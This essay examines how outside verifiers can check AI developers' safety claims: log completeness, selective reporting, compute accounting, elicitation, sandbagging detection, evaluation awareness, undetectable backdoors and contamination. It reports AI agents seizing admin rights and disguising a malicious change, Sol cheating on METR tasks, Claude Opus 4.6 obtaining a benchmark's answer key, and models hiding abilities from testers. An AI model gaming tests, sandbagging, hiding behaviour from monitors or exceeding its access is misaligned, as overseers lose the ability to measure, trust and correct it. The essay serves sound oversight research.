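Zhao proves that no amount of protection for a log can establish that it is complete. The proof compares two possible histories of the same month. In one, the developer ran its tests twice and logged both runs. In the other, it ran them three times and kept the third run out of the log. The log is identical in both histories, so any rule based only on the log must give the same answer in both. If that answer is that the developer logged every run, it is wrong in the second history. Signatures and outside checkpoints don't help, because the missing run changes neither.

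An auditor can tell a complete log from one with missing entries only by using a record that would differ between the two cases and that the party under examination doesn't write. Zhao illustrates this with an invented firm that claims a person approves every email its AI agent sends outside. The agent's log is signed and hash-chained, passes verification, and contains three emails with attachments. The mail gateway, which every outgoing email has to pass through, recorded four. Without another record, the auditor still can't conclude that the agent broke the rule. The agent may have sent the fourth email by an unlogged route, the log may have lost the entry, or a person may have used the same account.

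A second record is necessary but may not be enough, because it covers only the events that reach it. *HANSARD* (2026), a proposed design for recording groups of AI agents, places independent witnesses at five points an agent must use to act, including model calls and tool calls. Each witness numbers the events it records, so an omission leaves a visible gap in the numbering. The design still has to assume that nothing important happens on a channel without a witness.

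Dai and colleagues tested a second record of this kind, a ledger kept outside the harness that logged every message to and from the model and every process the agent started. Comparing the ledger with the harness's own record exposed all 28 of the false records that had passed the hash-chain check. In a later test with 84 new runs, under rules fixed in advance, the comparison found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms. On an earlier set, it found 109 of 115 alterations but also flagged 37 of 115 clean records under the exceptions the researchers had named beforehand.

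Careful reading was a poor substitute for the ledger. Without it, two of three AI models detected 49 per cent of the alterations. The third detected 85 per cent, but it also flagged 42 per cent of the clean records as altered. Groups of three human readers, deciding by majority, detected 37 per cent of the alterations.

The second writer must be independent of anyone the verifier suspects. Zhao's mail gateway belongs to the same firm as the agent, which is acceptable if the question is whether one team's agent misbehaved. A verifier who examines a whole AI company cannot treat its IT department as an outsider. Dai and colleagues' ledger has the same weakness, because its operator could rewrite it. To address this, they retrieved the model provider's copies of 708 calls, all of which matched the ledger exactly. But when an AI developer tests its own model on its own computers, the harness,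 the ledger and the provider's copies all belong to that developer.

Evaluators could avoid this problem for some tests by keeping the tasks and marking the answers on their own server. Every run would then have to pass through that server, and its log would give evaluators their own list of runs. This would work only while the developer has no copy of the tasks, so it can't cover public benchmarks or tests the developer wrote.

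### Publishing the best of several runs

A developer reports selectively if it runs a test several times and publishes only the most convenient result. This can be very effective even when the results differ only by chance. Suppose the invented model has an independent 20 per cent chance of solving each of the 50 tasks. On average it solves 10, which is exactly the developer's threshold. The standard deviation of one run's score is √(0.2 × 0.8 / 50), or about 5.7 percentage points. That is nearly 3 tasks, so scores of 7 and 13 are both unremarkable.

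Suppose the developer runs the test ten times and publishes the lowest score. If scores follow a bell curve, the lowest of ten is on average 1.54 standard deviations below the mean, or about 11 per cent (20 − 1.54 × 5.7). The bell curve is only an approximation because scores come in whole tasks, and the exact average for the lowest score is slightly higher.

| Number of runs | Average of the lowest score | Chance that at least one run scores below 10 tasks | Chance that at least one run scores 4 or less |
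|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0% | 44% | 2% |
| 5 | 13.6% | 95% | 9% |
| 10 | 11.7% | 99.7% | 17% |
| 20 | 10.1% | Over 99.9% | 31% |

A developer that runs the test ten times can therefore almost always publish a score below its threshold, and every entry in the log of the run it reports will be genuine. This can happen without any intent to mislead. A team that expects a low score may treat a high one as a sign of a bug, then change something and rerun the test until the result looks right.

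The calculation probably overstates the effect of luck in real tests. Models tend to solve some tasks nearly every time and others never, which makes repeated runs more alike than the formula assumes. But the developer can change the prompts, the tools or the number of attempts between runs, which may affect the score more than luck does.

Verifiers who are allowed to re-run the test can correct for luck without finding the hidden runs. The average of ten runs has a standard deviation of about 1.8 points, so a verifier who ran the test ten times would average close to 20 per cent and see that the published score was unusually low. If the verifier cannot repeat the test, because it is too expensive or the checkpoint no longer exists, a safeguard against hidden runs has to be in place before the first run.

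The remedy is pre-registration, in which the developer files a plan with an outside party before testing starts. The plan specifies the checkpoint, the tasks, the settings, the number of runs, the rule for discarding runs that crash, the method for combining scores and the threshold. If the plan specifies ten runs and the report contains one, anyone can see that nine are missing. Zhao similarly asks that the parties to any audit of an AI agent fix the policy, the period, the records and who writes them, and the decision rule before anyone reaches a verdict.

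Dai and colleagues registered 59 predictions for their own later experiments, reported that 45 came true, and published the ones that failed. They decided in advance to rely on an AI model's judgements about agent software only if human readers agreed with at least 80 per cent of them. In one part of the study the readers agreed with 26 of 33, one short of the target, so the researchers based no claims on those judgements. If they had not set the threshold beforehand, they could easily have accepted 79 per cent.

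Pre-registration doesn't stop a developer from experimenting first. It could run the test privately under many settings, find some that make the model underperform, and then register those. It could also file several plans with different parties and mention only the one that turned out well. A single registry that publishes the number of plans each company files would make it harder to hide the others. To expose private trial runs, verifiers would need a complete run record not written by the developer.

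### What a random sample misses

Even when the developer hands over every record, a verifier may have time to read only some of them. If a share f of the records is troubling and the verifier reads n records at random, the chance of missing every troubling one is (1 − f)ⁿ. For example, if 100 of 100,000 transcripts show the model sabotaging its work, a verifier who reads 1,000 has about a 37 per cent chance of seeing none of them. Cutting that chance to 5 per cent requires reading about 3,000 transcripts.

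This assumes that the reader recognises every troubling record they read. A reader who recognises only half, roughly the rate at which the AI models in Dai and colleagues' study recognised altered records, would find none in 1,000 transcripts about 61 per cent of the time. Verifiers can search for suspicious words instead of sampling, which finds more when the troubling records share a vocabulary. But a search misses any record that doesn't contain those words, and it doesn't show how many troubling records remain.

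The formula also applies only to records in the pool. If the developer first removes the hundred troubling transcripts, f falls to zero and a sample of any size will contain none of them. The table for repeated runs is likewise useful only to someone who knows how many runs there were. Rare problems are the hardest to find by sampling and the easiest to remove unnoticed, because a collection of 100,000 transcripts looks the same with a hundred missing.

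### Undisclosed models, training runs and incidents

Developers may also leave whole models or training runs off their lists. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips for months, so researchers have proposed tracking chip use, which they call compute accounting. The verifier establishes how many chips the developer has and multiplies that number by the hours in the period to get the total chip-hours. The developer declares what it ran, and the verifier checks these declarations. Petrie and colleagues say the verified workloads should add up to the full capacity of the data centres. Scher and Thiergart have the more modest aim of showing that too few unverified chip-hours remain for a violation.

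For example, 10,000 chips running for 90 days provide 21.6 million chip-hours. If the verifier can account for 97 per cent of them, 648,000 are left unaccounted for, which is as much as 300 chips could supply in that time. The company couldn't have trained a second frontier model with that, but it could have given an existing model extra training to make it fail the 50 hacking tasks. If one run of those tasks takes 80 chip-hours, it could instead have repeated the test 8,100 times.

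Advocates of compute accounting acknowledge this limit. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) considers only activities that use thousands of high-end chips over multiple months. The paper treats this restriction as partly an advantage, because it keeps inspectors away from smaller users, but also says that a frontier model may be dangerous even without large-scale use. Compute accounting could therefore support a company's claim that it trained no other large model. It does little to support claims about undisclosed evaluations, or about new versions of a declared model that were made with little compute.

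Checking the declarations is technically difficult. One option is to re-run parts of the declared work to see whether the results match, but this requires a data centre that both sides trust with the company's secrets. Baker and colleagues also consider security features inside the chips, devices that intercept the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure properties such as power use. They expect that a determined company or state could get around all of these until research and infrastructure have advanced substantially. Scher and Thiergart similarly concluded in 2024 that most of the methods they reviewed needed years of research and development. Inspectors could, however, start counting chips in known data centres immediately.

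A company or state could also spread a training run over many small sites, which Scher and Thiergart call a core difficulty. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) suggests that governments search financial and procurement records for the chips, much as banks detect customers who split a large payment into small ones. It also recommends physical inspections, because finding one site can expose the rest. The United States and Russia set a precedent by inspecting each other's nuclear facilities 18 times a year from 2011 to 2022.

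Most of this research assumes that a government is trying to cheat. Auditing one company is easier, and the auditor may be able to check the company's statements against bills from the cloud provider that rents it chips. Employees could also report violations. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes ready to use now, although how well they work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. Whistleblowers may therefore be less likely to expose a few unreported test runs, which may involve two or three people, than a secret training run on thousands of chips, which would involve many.

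Records of chip use don't show whether an incident occurred. If a model harms someone outside the developer, the victim has their own records, and a verifier can compare them with the developer's account. If a model misbehaves on the developer's internal systems and does no visible damage, the developer may hold the only record. Unless staff speak up, disclosure may then depend mainly on the legal penalty for omitting the incident.

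### Having the records and reading them

A verifier with nearly all the records may still be unable to read them, as happened in the outside investigation of OpenAI's Hugging Face incident in July 2026. Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research examined how the agents had behaved. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) has a long section on the investigation's limits, so it is unusually good evidence of what verifiers can achieve with such access.

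OpenAI provided two main records. One was a copy of an unauthorised message board that the agents had used, with more than 70,000 messages and files. The other was a set of transcripts, each showing one agent's actions and written reasoning. By the second visit the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. To test whether the set was complete, they took 100 random messages from the board and looked in the set for the agents that wrote them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the investigators could trace only three of those to an agent in the set. OpenAI repeated the test with a larger sample and concluded that the set held roughly 30 per cent of the activity.

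After the investigators reported this gap, OpenAI invited them back and supplied a much larger set, which it had selected with a simple search for the board's name. This brought the total to about 1,300 transcripts. In a new sample of 100 messages, the investigators traced 93 to the exact action that produced them and believed they had found the authors of six more. They concluded that their transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95 per cent of the board's activity. Because many transcripts had gaps, they covered a little over 90 per cent of the activity itself. The sample alone is slightly weaker evidence than the first figure suggests, because even if the authors of 4.7 per cent of all messages were missing from the transcripts, a sample of 100 would include at most one such message about one time in twenty.

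The test worked because the board and the transcripts were separate records of the same events, which met Zhao's condition. Without the board, nobody outside OpenAI could have known that the first set of transcripts was so incomplete. But OpenAI supplied both records, so the test couldn't detect an agent that was missing from both. It also covered only communication on that board, and the investigators found signs that agents had exchanged a small amount of information elsewhere.

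The agents could also have damaged the evidence. OpenAI said that by 19 July they had gained administrator rights over the system hosting the board, and it copied the board the next day. The investigators thought it unlikely that agents had altered the board in any important way, but couldn't rule it out. They also estimated that over 7 per cent of the transcripts contained tool calls that agents had faked as an experiment. The fakes they found were small and obvious, but they acknowledged that sufficiently successful tampering might not show in a transcript.

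Several other points rested on OpenAI's word. OpenAI attested that the transcripts were unredacted, and the investigators saw no sign that they weren't. It chose 26 June to 13 July as the period under investigation, although it said agents had been using such boards in training since May and continued to compromise its infrastructure after 13 July. The investigators saw only one transcript from the days before 6 July, and OpenAI attested that they were missing no critical steps from those days. They had better evidence for the end date, because Hugging Face also reported cutting off the agents on 13 July and the transcripts were consistent with that date.

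Time limited the investigators as much as access did. OpenAI and METR had planned two days on site, which grew to six over three visits. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. Even at one million each, 1,300 transcripts would contain about a billion words, or roughly 30 years of full-time reading for one person. The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI.

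These agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which was hard to read and check. One agent overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying. When one of the studied agents submitted a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository under a harmless description, the analysis didn't make clear that this was deceptive. Mother Jones reports that Ryan Greenblatt, the contractor from Redwood Research, later wrote that the output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

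GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the incident, accounting for about 5 per cent of the agents involved. The investigators noticed no lies in its analysis, but they weren't confident that they would have detected one. Using a model from another company would have removed this conflict of interest, but that model could still have made ordinary mistakes. The investigators also ran twelve automated searches of the transcripts for specific behaviours. For several of these, including the search for attempts to evade security monitoring, they didn't have time to read much of the analysis of the full set.

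The investigators still defend using AI agents, because they could not otherwise have done the work in the time they had, but they say they are less confident in their findings than they would be for a simpler incident. They also describe OpenAI's staff as forthcoming. They asked what the agents under investigation did and why, but not how the behaviour arose in training. According to The Decoder, METR acknowledges that a full investigation, which would include those causes, could take weeks or months.

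## Whether the tests drew out what the model can do

Even if a verifier knows it has the right model and complete records, the records show only what the model did during the tests, while the safety claim is about what the model can do. A model that breaks into a practice network in a fair test can do so, but one that fails may lack the ability or may have been tested with the wrong prompts, too few tools or too few attempts.

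The number of attempts alone can change a model's score considerably. Suppose the invented model always solves 4 of the 50 hacking tasks and has a 2 per cent chance per attempt of solving each of the other 46. With one attempt per task, it will usually score 4 or 5. With ten, its chance of solving each of the 46 rises to about 18 per cent (1 − 0.98¹⁰), and it will solve about 12 tasks on average, above the developer's threshold of 10. A patient attacker can easily make ten attempts, but a re-run with one attempt per task would usually still give a score of 4 or 5.

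A verifier can see from the logs how many attempts the model had, and can correct for too few. Correcting for a better method that the verifier has never heard of is much harder.

### One model, two harnesses

In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got two very different scores on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar turn-based games whose rules the player must work out. The score compares the number of actions a model needs with the number people need. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, ran Astra in two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets the model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's own tools for managing long tasks, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense the conversation when it gets too long.

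| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Rounded cost, Standard | Rounded cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

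A verifier who knew only the Standard harness could have tested all six effort levels, spent about $240,000 and reported a best score of 62.7 per cent, which would have looked thorough. If the games had tested a dangerous ability with a threshold of 80 per cent, the verifier would have cleared a model that could score almost 100. More computing time wouldn't have helped much, because Astra scored 34 points higher in OpenAI's harness with reasoning effort set to none than in the Standard harness at maximum effort.

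OpenAI had known about the problem since at least July. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) examines the poor results of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. It reports that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game afresh each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. Changing both settings raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent and cut its output to a sixth. OpenAI already used these settings in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding product, so the benchmark measured a weaker version of the model than its customers had.

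ARC Prize had good reason to use a shared, minimal harness, which allows a fair comparison between companies. It now also reports scores from the provider's own harness, but the two kinds of score are easy to mix up. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many outlets, including TNW itself, compared Astra's 99.9 per cent in the provider's harness with Sol's 7.8 per cent in the standard one. A safety verifier needs to know the most a model can do, so the score from the provider's harness is the relevant one.

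OpenAI explained the better settings in public because it wanted a higher score. A developer that wanted its model to score low on hacking would have an incentive to keep such settings to itself. Verifiers can ask for the developer's recommended settings, and OpenAI gave METR a setup guide for the Codex harness when METR tested Sol. The safest course is to run the test with both the developer's method and the verifier's own, and to report the higher score. The verifier can also compare the guide with the settings of the product on sale, but it still has to take the developer's word that the guide describes the best method the developer knows.

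### Three scores from the same runs

A test result also depends on how the evaluator marks the answers. METR (2026) tested Sol on a set of software tasks before its release in June to estimate its 50 per cent time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would take, that the model completes half the time. METR found that Sol cheated more often than any public model it had evaluated in the same harness. By cheating, METR means exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

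| What METR does with cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts them as failures, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discards them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, although all three come from the same runs. Each rule has a drawback. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure assumes that the model couldn't have solved the task honestly, which nobody knows because it cheated instead. Counting it as a success credits the model with a skill it may not have used. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks, so the interval for that estimate extends past five years of full-time work. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that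 the usual rule puts Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from earlier in the year.

This uncertainty comes from deciding what should count as a success and has nothing to do with OpenAI's honesty. METR had the transcripts, and no statement from the developer could have settled that decision. METR was right to publish all three estimates, because readers can then choose the counting rule that fits their question. Someone worried about a model that breaks rules to reach a goal may reasonably care more about the highest figure.

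Still, METR considered none of the three robust. It instead judged that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks based partly on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and partly on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. Once its own measurement had failed, METR therefore relied more on OpenAI's word. Evaluators may have to do this more often. In METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned in November that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

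### Deliberate underperformance

Better harnesses and more attempts help if the model is doing its best. Researchers use the word sandbagging for a model that conceals its true capabilities in a test. Developers could cause it on purpose to mislead an evaluator, or by accident, when an attempt to remove a dangerous ability only hides it. A model could also do it in pursuit of its own goals. The score is misleading in each case. *Propensities Please* explains why sandbagging is hard to detect: it is underperformance relative to the model's true capability, which the tester may not know. (*Propensities Please* (2026) itself tests models with a fictional dangerous-capability evaluation.)

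*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest that the UK AI Security Institute, the nonprofit FAR.AI and Anthropic ran to find out how well investigators could detect sandbagging. A red team of three or four people prepared five language models. Two, Cedar and Oak, underperformed on some tests unless the prompt contained a secret password, which let the organisers confirm that the ability was still there. The other three were harmless, though two had odd habits, such as switching languages, that might arouse suspicion. A blue team of similar size had to identify the sandbagging models without knowing how the red team had made any of them.

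In the first phase the blue team had 160 person-hours, the model weights and permission to use any method except training. It classified one of the five models correctly, fewer than expected from tossing a coin. It was more than 90 per cent sure that each of the three harmless models was sandbagging, and the only model it recommended as fit to deploy was Cedar, which was sandbagging broadly. One of the harmless models was a copy of a small model the team had been given as a trusted reference, with extra layers that did nothing. The team expected more of the copy because it looked bigger, so it found the copy's ordinary mistakes suspicious.

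White-box tools did better than reading transcripts, but they didn't change the outcome. The blue team used probes, simple classifiers trained to recognise a pattern in a model's activations associated with dishonesty. The probes correctly gave high readings for Cedar on many tests, but they also responded to harmless habits such as double negatives, and they were of no use on Oak. The team couldn't tell which readings to believe, so it largely ignored them. Researchers who knew the answers later tried other internal methods and found some promising signs, but no strong evidence that those methods would have let the blue team win.

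In the second phase the blue team had another 80 person-hours and could train the models. It trained each model repeatedly on a single correct solution to a task from the test, then tested it again. Cedar's scores rose sharply, and the team identified it. The final result was still only two correct out of five, because the team became less suspicious of Oak. Oak hid only its ability to solve hacking challenges with software tools, and the team ran out of time before trying the method on those tasks. When the researchers tried it after the contest, Oak's score rose by about 35 percentage points.

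Training the models worked better for measuring ability than for detecting deceit. It drew out the full performance of both sandbagging models, but it also raised a harmless model's score on difficult science questions by 10 points, so an increase doesn't prove that a model was holding back. A verifier who wants to know what a model can do may not need to know whether it was holding back, and can train it, test it again and use the higher score. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers do this for now. An outside verifier would need permission to train the model, which most don't have.

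The contest is a poor guide to detection rates in general. It involved one blue team and a few models, and both sandbagging models came from the same original, Llama-3.3-70B. Models with a password may also be easier to unlock than models that sandbag as a result of their own reasoning. But that reasoning might appear in the chain of thought and reveal the sandbagging, whereas the contest's models could underperform without it.

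Later experiments give reasons to doubt both probes and training. Soopal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Sandbagging Detection Under Adaptive Attack*, worked with small models that failed mathematics problems only when the prompt announced an audit. A probe that seemed to detect these models perfectly was in fact detecting their extra training, since it also flagged at least 99 per cent of the answers from two harmless models with similar extra training. The researchers then trained probes to distinguish sandbagging models from harmless ones made in the same way. They had decided beforehand that such a probe must work on at least four of five training runs not used to build it, but it worked on one, or two with a wider range of harmless models for comparison.

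This is a serious problem for auditors, because every commercial model has had extra training. To calibrate a probe, an auditor would want an honest model with the same training, and only the developer could supply one. The auditor would then have to take the developer's word that the comparison model was honest.

Soopal and colleagues also tried training one of their sandbagging models on 50 correct solutions, using prompts that didn't announce an audit. Its accuracy under audit fell from 4 to 1 per cent. Taylor and colleagues similarly found that training on one kind of task did not reliably reveal ability that a model hid on another. Verifiers should therefore train the model on examples that match the real test as closely as possible, including the wording around the questions. A detector's past success is also weak evidence, since Soopal and colleagues found that a detector that catches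 a fixed case may miss an adapted one.

Methods that require fewer resources have done no better. Psychologists who suspect a patient of faking memory loss use multiple-choice questions, because even a person who knows nothing will guess some answers correctly. On 100 questions with four options each, guessing gives about 25 correct answers, and a score of 10 would happen by chance less than one time in a thousand. Someone who scores that low probably knows the correct answers and is avoiding them. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) tried this test on small language models instructed to underperform. The models tended to favour certain answer positions instead of avoiding the correct answers, so the test did not expose them. A follow-up, *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026), treats such patterns as a possible warning sign but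 acknowledges that a sophisticated model could imitate normal patterns. Neither approach would help with the 50 hacking tasks, where a model without the necessary skills scores zero.

Asking the model whether it is sandbagging is unreliable too. In *Did you lie?* (2026), researchers asked several models 11 yes-or-no questions about sandbagging. An ordinary Llama-3.3-70B falsely confessed on 3 questions and a smaller Llama on 6, while three models from other families did not falsely confess on any.

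Developers do look for sandbagging themselves. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes Anthropic's account of one check, in which it took a random sample of 1,000 transcripts from its dangerous-capability tests and had another of its models grade them for signs of refusal or deliberate error. A researcher read the transcripts that were flagged, and the check found no explicit sandbagging. Even with perfect grading, a clean sample of 1,000 is compatible with sandbagging in up to 0.3 per cent of transcripts, at 95 per cent confidence. A larger weakness is that the check can detect only sandbagging that is visible in the text, and the blue team had found nothing suspicious in Cedar's text.

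### Models that recognise a test

A model needs a cue to sandbag selectively, and many models can tell a test from ordinary use, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. It affects tests of behaviour even more than tests of ability, since a model could behave well only when it is watched. OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam, quoted by NPR, wrote of models that "we are losing the ability to evaluate them" in situations where they believe nobody is watching.

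Recognising a test, saying so and acting on it are different things, and the evidence for each differs. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that probes could distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones using the activations of all six open-weight models it examined. Given one prompt of each kind, the best probe for each model would identify the test prompt more than 70 per cent of the time. This shows that the model contains information that separates the two kinds of prompt, but not that it uses that information. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found remarks about being tested in only a tiny share of its transcripts. It treats that share as a lower bound on how often models notice a test, since a model may notice without writing it down.

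Researchers disagree about how much a model's awareness of being tested changes its behaviour. Anthropic found that suppressing this awareness inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 made the model misbehave more often in some scenarios staged to tempt it. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites another experiment, in which models that said they were being tested behaved much the same as those that didn't. The paper also reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of one model's alignment because the model seemed to recognise the test. That was sensible, because a clean result would have meant little and publishing it could have reassured people without good reason.

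Monitoring the chain of thought can help when the model reasons openly. *In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that models whose prompts gave them a reason to underperform almost always wrote down their decision to do so. But *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) points to evidence that models may behave more safely because of what they learned about evaluations in training, even if they never mention a test. If so, the safety case has to address whether the training data described the tests, and usually only the developer knows that.

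When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, it agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low but not negligible. Its main disagreement was that evaluation awareness, the model's recognition that it is being tested, might have weakened the alignment tests. METR added that its confidence came partly from the weeks the public had already spent using the model without a major incident. Public use is good evidence because it doesn't depend on the developer's word and the model isn't being tested, but it comes too late to inform the decision to release the model.

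In its review of Sol, METR took some comfort from the model's obvious misconduct, since a company that catches and reports overt cheating would probably catch worse things too. It warned that it could be more worried by a future model that showed much less misconduct, because that model might have learned to avoid detection. An evaluator who tests only the finished model can't tell an improvement from better concealment. METR says that telling them apart requires deep access to the company's internal systems, to see how the behaviour changed during training.

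### Backdoors that testing cannot find

A backdoor is a hidden feature that makes a model behave differently when its input contains a secret signal. A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into categories, such as loan applications to approve or reject. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that whoever trains a classifier can give it a backdoor controlled by a secret key. Anyone with the key can change an input slightly and get the opposite answer. No efficient program can tell this classifier from one without a backdoor unless it has the key.

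They proved two versions of this result, which differ in what the examiner can see:

| | Black-box version | White-box version |
|---|---|---|
| What the examiner has | Permission to send inputs and read outputs | The full description of the model and its training data |
| Which models it covers | Any classifier | Classifiers trained with a method called random Fourier features, and a type of random network with one hidden layer |
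| What it assumes | Secure digital signatures exist | Certain problems about lattices, or about finding a faint pattern in random data, are too hard for any efficient program |

The black-box assumption is hard to reject because much of internet security already depends on it. If it holds, an examiner who can only query the model can't find a single input on which it differs from the honest version, even after a billion queries.

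The theorem is about classifiers, so it doesn't apply directly to large language models, which generate text. It also shows that a trainer can hide a switch that changes an answer, but doesn't establish whether a trainer could hide a complex skill such as hacking. Even so, if a developer is willing to cheat, a black-box evaluation can't rule out different behaviour on a prompt that only the developer knows, no matter how many test prompts the model behaves well on.

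The white-box version is much weaker evidence about language models, because it covers random networks with one hidden layer and no frontier model is one. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extends it to language models, but only under stronger cryptographic assumptions and only if training ends by deliberately scrambling the model's program, which ordinary training does not do. For a normal language model with open weights, nobody has proved that a backdoor must be undetectable, but there is also no known method that is certain to find one.

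*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves a more encouraging result about attacks that can influence the model only through the labels on its training examples. If a backdoor can be installed this way, a defender can also learn it, given the weights and as many labelled examples of the secret signal as the attacker used. Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters were consistent with the proof. The result doesn't show where the defender could get those examples, or whether a given model has a backdoor.

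This helps a developer who fears that an outsider has tampered with its training data. It is much less help to someone auditing the developer, because the developer controls the whole training process and the weights, and the proof doesn't cover backdoors planted through either. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest remedies that don't require finding the backdoor, such as proving that the training followed an agreed procedure. They add that such a proof is much harder when the trainer also supplies the expertise, as every frontier developer does. Without it, the verifier has only the developer's statement that it built in no hidden behaviour and did not suppress any capability.

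None of this is evidence that any AI company has planted a backdoor. In most audits, weak elicitation is a far more likely cause of a misleadingly low score, so a verifier with limited time should deal with it first.

### Leaked test items

A model's successes can also mislead if it had access to the answers. Developers train models on text from the internet, so a test posted there can end up in the training data along with its solutions. Researchers call this contamination. A model with web access can also find the answers during the test. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.6 suspected a difficult research question came from a benchmark, identified the benchmark and obtained all 1,266 answers from its protected answer key.

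In a test of dangerous abilities, leaked answers make a model look more dangerous than it is. This errs on the side of caution, and the developer has a strong incentive to point it out. Leaks are a worse problem in tests of behaviour, because a model that has seen the scenarios may have learned the approved response without behaving that way elsewhere. Leaked items also make a test easier for the model to recognise.

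A verifier can search the training data for the test questions if the developer allows it, but a simple search will miss paraphrases and translations. Writing new tasks of the same difficulty is a better check and needs no access to the data. Suppose a model solves 60 per cent of 50 published tasks and 35 per cent of 50 new ones. The standard error of the difference is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 50 + 0.35 × 0.65 / 50), or just under 10 percentage points, so the 25-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance. It suggests contamination if the new tasks are no harder.

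The usual remedy is a private test set, which the evaluator never publishes. ARC Prize keeps its main ARC-AGI-3 games out of public view and calls them semi-private. Complete secrecy is difficult when the developer hosts the model, because the evaluator must send each question to the developer's servers. The developer could record the questions and use them in later training, and the evaluator would have only the developer's promise not to. Evaluators can retire questions after one use, which is expensive, or run the test in a secure enclave.

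Private tests also require the public to trust the evaluator, because outsiders can't inspect the questions for errors or unfair scoring. An evaluator can reduce the need for that trust by publishing a few sample tasks and a cryptographic commitment to the rest, then releasing the full set once it has been retired. Anyone could then check that the questions were reasonable and that the evaluator hadn't changed them after seeing the results.

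## Written assurances about training and internal practice

Even from a well-run test, verifiers don't learn much of what the developer knows. The developer knows what behaviour it rewarded in training and whether that training shaped the model's chain of thought (the reasoning text a model writes before its answer). It also knows what employees have seen the model do and whether an internal team has had better results than the verifier.

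Verifiers can ask the developer for a written assurance, a formal statement that such a fact is true. They accept it in place of direct evidence, much as financial auditors accept representations from a company's managers.

Some of these facts are hard to discover any other way. On 11 November 2025, while METR was testing OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, OpenAI told it which checkpoint was final. The next day, OpenAI said that a bug might have affected this checkpoint and that METR should ideally repeat its tests. Someone who saw only the scores might have mistaken the bug's effects for the model's limits.

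### METR's assurance checklist

METR introduced what it calls an assurance checklist in its August 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), OpenAI's answers made METR more confident that its capability measurements and its monitoring of the model's reasoning were not misleading. METR left the exact wording out of the published evaluation. Lucas Sato of METR later said that this and the other redactions did not affect the conclusions.

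Two months later, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) included a similar checklist in full. Anthropic had argued that its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low risk of sabotage, meaning actions a model takes on its own that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. METR listed ten assumptions it wanted to make when assessing this argument and asked whether Anthropic could confirm each one, with a brief explanation.

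| What METR asked Anthropic to confirm | Premise it supports | Evidence that could replace Anthropic's word |
|---|---|---|
| No training aimed at silently reducing abilities in autonomy or AI research, or likely to do so | Low scores reflect low ability | Training records, and extra training by the verifier to recover hidden abilities |
| No undisclosed innovations that substantially affect dangerous abilities, such as learning during use or a notepad shared by many copies | METR assessed the system as Anthropic uses it | Inspection of internal tools and of the software that runs the model |
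| No unusually large amount of computation between one visible token and the next | Complex reasoning has to appear in the chain of thought | The model's code, and measurements of computation per token |
| No known reason for the chain of thought to look misleadingly clear, honest or harmless, including rewards or penalties for what it said | The chain of thought is good evidence of what the model is trying to do | Random samples of the text that the scoring program saw in training |
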